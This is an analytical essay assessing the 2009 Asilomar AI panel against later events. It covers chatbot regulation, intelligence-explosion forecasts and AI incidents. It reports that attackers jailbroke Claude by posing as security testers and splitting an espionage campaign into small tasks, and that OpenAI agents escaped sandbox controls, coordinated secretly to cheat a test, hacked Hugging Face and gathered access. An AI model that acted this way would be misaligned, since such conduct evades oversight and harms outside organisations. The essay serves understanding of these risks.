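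Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which gives the law more force than any of the codes written around 2010. On the day he signed it, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children off companion chatbots unless the companies could rule out certain harms. He thought the stricter bill might amount to a ban. The Sharkeys and Bryson had argued over a similar choice, and California, like Bryson, trusted warnings and supervision.

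The duty to disclose is weak because it applies only when a "reasonable" person would be fooled. If a woman with dementia believes that a chatbot is her friend, but most people would not, the company might not have to tell her anything. The Academy and the Sparrows worried most about people like her.

China's rules for human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. Regulators' December 2025 draft went well beyond disclosure. It barred companies from aiming to replace users' social contact or make users dependent. After two hours of continuous use, the service would have to suggest a break. If a user threatened suicide, a human would have to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The draft also forbade services that imitate an older user's relatives, a ban that resembles the Academy's warning about machines that use a familiar voice.

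The rules seem to have affected what companies offer. Shortly before the rules took effect, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom agents with human-like personalities. Disabling the agents protects people from manipulation, but it also takes them away from users who knew what they were talking to.

Both approaches rely partly on telling people that the companion is a machine, which corrects a false belief but may not prevent attachment. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary, who had watched him work on it for months and knew it was only a program, asked him to leave the room after she had typed a few exchanges with it.

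## How have the Asilomar panel's judgements held up?

The panel was right to prepare for criminals and governments using AI in attacks, and to want better ways of predicting what complex systems will do. Its doubts about an intelligence explosion were reasonable in 2009. Many leading researchers, including Eric Horvitz, who set up the panel, no longer share those doubts, though nobody has shown that an explosion will happen.

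### What grew out of the panel

Horvitz thought the panel had raised more issues than one group could settle, so in early 2014 he proposed a hundred-year study to Stanford University, which accepted that June. In the founding memo, he planned for a standing committee to recruit a new panel every five years to assess AI's effects on people and society.

The memo gave loss of control more space than the panel's report had. Horvitz asked how a dangerous superintelligence might arise and what research could make one less likely. But he expected these concerns to remain outweighed by the harm from delays in using AI, such as deaths that better hospital software could have prevented. He also worried that anxiety about machines might slow useful research. The study's first report, in 2016, found no reason to consider AI an imminent threat to humanity.

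The panel also influenced a January 2015 open letter, which collected more than 8,000 signatures. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, the article behind the letter, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) called their proposals a "natural continuation" of the panel's work and similar projects. Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman, gave them feedback.

The panel had asked for research on verifying how complex systems behave. Russell and colleagues explained that verification isn't enough, because engineers can prove that a system meets its specification and still find that the specification was wrong. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible could keep emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. Russell and colleagues therefore also wanted research on choosing the right specification, on security,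 and on how people could correct a system that was already running.

They quoted the panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion but replaced its doubts about a "large-scale loss of control" with an ellipsis. They may only have wanted to save space. Still, the quotation appears in a section on keeping control of AI, and readers wouldn't learn from it that the panel had doubted the danger.

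Russell and colleagues also disagreed with the panel about how to respond to an unlikely danger. The panel wanted to reassure the public and refocus attention on nearer problems. Russell and colleagues argued that a modest amount of research is worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely, just as people insure their homes against fires they don't expect. This is a good argument for doing some research, but not for any particular amount.

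### How researchers changed their minds

About five years after Asilomar, Selman noticed a change of sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers. He thought the main reason was that machines were finally starting to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades developing planning and reasoning methods that assumed something else would supply the perceptions. Selman said the car that Sebastian Thrun's team sent across the desert in 2005 had driven "blind". It could tell drivable ground from obstacles but recognise little else.

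The improvement came from neural networks. Their core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed far more computing power and data than anyone had then, and many researchers had given up on them. Selman admitted that the field hadn't predicted this. He still doubted that computers could manage common sense, and offered this test: "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." A person knows at once that "it" means the table. Language models now routinely get sentences like this right.

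By 2023 the panel's scepticism was no longer clearly the majority view. Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* cites a survey of machine learning researchers in which 53% thought an explosion at least 50% likely. The institute campaigns for limits on AI, and its summary omits that respondents were rating how likely a particular argument was to be broadly correct. That argument assumes that AI does nearly all research and development. A respondent who expected AI to take a century to reach that point could still have agreed with the argument.

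Horvitz's own change of view is easier to follow. In June 2026, he and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, warned in the journal *Science* that the window for understanding AI was narrowing (Udinmwen, 2026, *Researchers warn advanced AI agents are quietly creating a knowledge gap*). Their first concern was AI that designs and improves other AI, according to a Vietnamese report, Báo Gia Lai's *Cảnh báo AI đang tiến hóa vượt ngoài tầm hiểu biết*. That September, Horvitz co-wrote a paper urging governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion.

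Others have moved further, including Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and people to make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

### Malicious use

In 2009 Horvitz and Selman wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet used advances in AI for malicious purposes. They made no forecast, but they wanted researchers to work on defences before there was any evidence of such attacks.

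Sixteen years after the Asilomar panel met, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The attackers told Anthropic's model, Claude, that they worked for security companies and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate on its own.

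Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People stayed in the loop by choosing the targets and approving the main steps, such as moving from scouting to breaking in. In one example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a company's data, and the human operator spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and deciding what to steal. Claude also made up findings, such as passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results.

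The panel correctly named hostile governments as likely users, but it imagined malware that would spend a long time learning about a person or an organisation before acting. These attackers instead rented a commercial product and combined it with mostly ordinary, freely available tools. Renting made them easier to stop, because Anthropic could see what they were doing and ban their accounts. A group that ran an open model on its own computers wouldn't face that risk.

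Anthropic is the only source for most of these details. It could see only how its own model was used, and it argued in the same report that Claude is crucial for defence. But this was not the only case. Malpedia, a research inventory of malware, lists 37 labelled groups or operations under Anthropic's next major misuse report, from September 2026. The panel's advice to prepare early was sound, but its statement that such attacks hadn't happened is out of date.

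### Attacks that nobody ordered

The panel wanted research to "minimize unexpected outcomes" from complex systems. One such outcome occurred at OpenAI in July 2026. According to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), several of its models were taking internal security tests when they got around the controls that kept them off the internet and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI described these as "dangerous actions that no human directed".

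METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI by two people from METR, a group that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The Redwood investigator, Greenblatt (2026), wrote that about 1,200 AI agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a test, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

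The agents don't seem to have intended any harm. At first, Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's data. Later investigations found that most of the agents already had a way to cheat but had read that the test's scorer might reject it, so they kept hacking for days to get their answers accepted. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make that check, and the extra hacking didn't improve their scores. Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised.

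Impossible tasks contributed to the problem. Before the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and OpenAI also found that earlier training had rewarded some similar cheating.

Russell and colleagues had anticipated much of this in 2015, when they warned that very capable systems trained by reward might try to manipulate the reward. They wanted research on containers for AI systems and on defending against attacks from within. The panel's report proposed nothing so specific, although the research it requested could have covered both topics.

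The incident also supports Steve Omohundro's 2008 argument that machines with very different goals would all try to acquire resources. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. However, the agents were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards, so their behavior is weak evidence of how AI systems act in ordinary use.

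Whether this was the loss of control that the panel doubted depends on its scale and duration. The first message on the board dates from 12 May. One team at OpenAI noticed some of the activity in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't grasp its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warnings. After a security alert on 19 July, OpenAI investigated and began stopping the tests. It had lost control of some agents for a while but could still shut them down.

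The panel's doubt about a large-scale loss of control has therefore held up, but the incident counts against relying on human supervision, because a person can't veto an attack they don't know about. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models did something that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these incidents aren't known to have caused real-world harm.

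According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the break-in was as much a failure of alignment (the models pursued the wrong goals) as of security. One of its remedies is to devote much more computing power to software that monitors the models' written reasoning. Selman's slides had suggested a similar separate AI module to monitor a running system.

### An intelligence explosion

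Some panelists wanted researchers to define an intelligence explosion better and to distinguish its kinds. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* has since done this by separating three feedback loops, in which AI improves its own software, designs better chips, or helps build more chip factories. The software loop could be the fastest because it doesn't require building chips or factories.

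The paper Horvitz co-wrote is mainly about this loop. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern neural networks; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, GovAI's summary of the paper, defines such an explosion as years of AI progress happening in months or less. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced AI today. Because software can be copied, a company whose AI matched expert researchers could add the equivalent of millions more.

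In 2009 a commenter on Lance Fortnow's blog objected that each improvement might be smaller than the last. The paper treats this as something to measure, using a number, *r*, which is roughly how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort doubles. If *r* is 1.5, doubling the effort makes the software about 2.8 times as efficient, so the same computers can run 2.8 times as many AI researchers, and progress speeds up. If *r* is 0.5, they can run only 1.4 times as many, and progress slows down.

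董 reports in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese article on the paper, that studies of three areas of AI research put the central estimate of *r* between about 1.2 and 1.9. If AI did all the research and returns stayed that high, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

Those estimates of *r* come from a period when researchers' computing power for experiments was also growing. A million AI researchers sharing the same computers might spend most of their time waiting. The paper calls an explosion far from certain. According to Olson, the obstacles it names include limited computing power, work that is hard to automate, diminishing returns and long training runs.

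*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) argues that the last obstacle matters more than people had realised. Growth can't become infinite, as talk of a "singularity" implies it will, unless the time needed to produce each new generation of AI quickly shrinks towards zero. Training a large model takes weeks or months. But progress could still become ten times faster, which would be enough to cause trouble.

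Economists have also found a reason to expect more growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* models an economy in which advances in one field of research help others, and a richer economy can pay for more research. Together these effects can make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

### What the companies' figures show

Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its AI systems did 26% of its research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. It used its own models to make these ratings. OpenAI reported that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) mentions "tentative" projections that AI will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028.

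In the same month, however, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of development. The two findings are compatible. Suppose AI does part of the work instantly, and people do the rest as slowly as before:

| Share of the work done by AI | Pace of development |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times as fast |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Even with these generous assumptions, 26% isn't enough to double the pace. Most of the acceleration comes when AI takes over the last few tasks that people still do. The lack of a doubling in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that an explosion will never happen. The rise from 1% to 26% is also poor evidence that one is close, because the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first.

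CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a similar disagreement about how to interpret AI's growing role in research. Some observers see it as the start of the feedback loop that I. J. Good described in the 1960s. Others think it is more like the move from machine code to modern programming languages, which made programmers far more productive without causing an intelligence explosion.

OpenAI's pauses may also slow AI development. It delayed some of its most advanced training runs after the Hugging Face incident, and by late September it had paused training of its most capable models. In their interim report of August 2009, the panel's chairs contrasted AI with the biology of 1975, when researchers had recently halted some of their experiments. That contrast no longer holds, but the biologists' moratorium covered a whole field, whereas OpenAI stopped only its own work and its competitors could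 carry on.

### Today's sceptics

HotNews.ro's Romanian report *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* notes that Yann LeCun, often called one of the three "godfathers" of AI along with Hinton and Bengio, took no part in the paper. LeCun thinks language models will never reach human-level intelligence because they learn mostly from text and lack a good model of the physical world. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that language models don't reason reliably.

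Both objections may be correct without ruling out an explosion in software. An AI system can write code, run an experiment and measure the result without understanding the physical world as well as a plumber does. If LeCun is right, though, the systems may get stuck on the parts of research that need new ideas, which could well be the last few per cent in the table.

"AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues instead that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because hospitals, firms and governments adopt new methods slowly, however quickly laboratories invent them. This is a strong objection to predictions of sudden economic transformation. It is weaker against fears about loss of control, because an AI system can harm an organisation that never adopted it, as happened when the research model broke into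 Hugging Face's servers.

### A forecast that failed, or a reasonable one?

The panel's doubt about an intelligence explosion hasn't been proved wrong, since none has happened and the panel gave neither a probability nor a date. The doubt was also reasonable in 2009, when machines could barely recognise everyday objects and progress in AI had disappointed those who knew the field best.

A reasonable forecast can still turn out to be wrong. Russell and colleagues recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford knew of no method that would work, just as the panel knew of none for making machines that could do research. In both cases, it would be a mistake to conclude from the lack of a known method that the technology was far off.

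The panel avoided part of that mistake by asking for more research on intelligence explosions. It was less careful when it recommended that scientists tell the public how comfortable they were. Slow progress was no evidence that people could control very capable machines, and whether they can is still an open question.

The predictions of David McAllester, who chaired the subgroup on long-term concerns, have held up better than the majority's so far. In 2009 he predicted that people would converse easily with computers, which has come true. He also thought an AI chain reaction could follow within a couple of decades, or by about 2029. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimates a 60% or greater chance that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.
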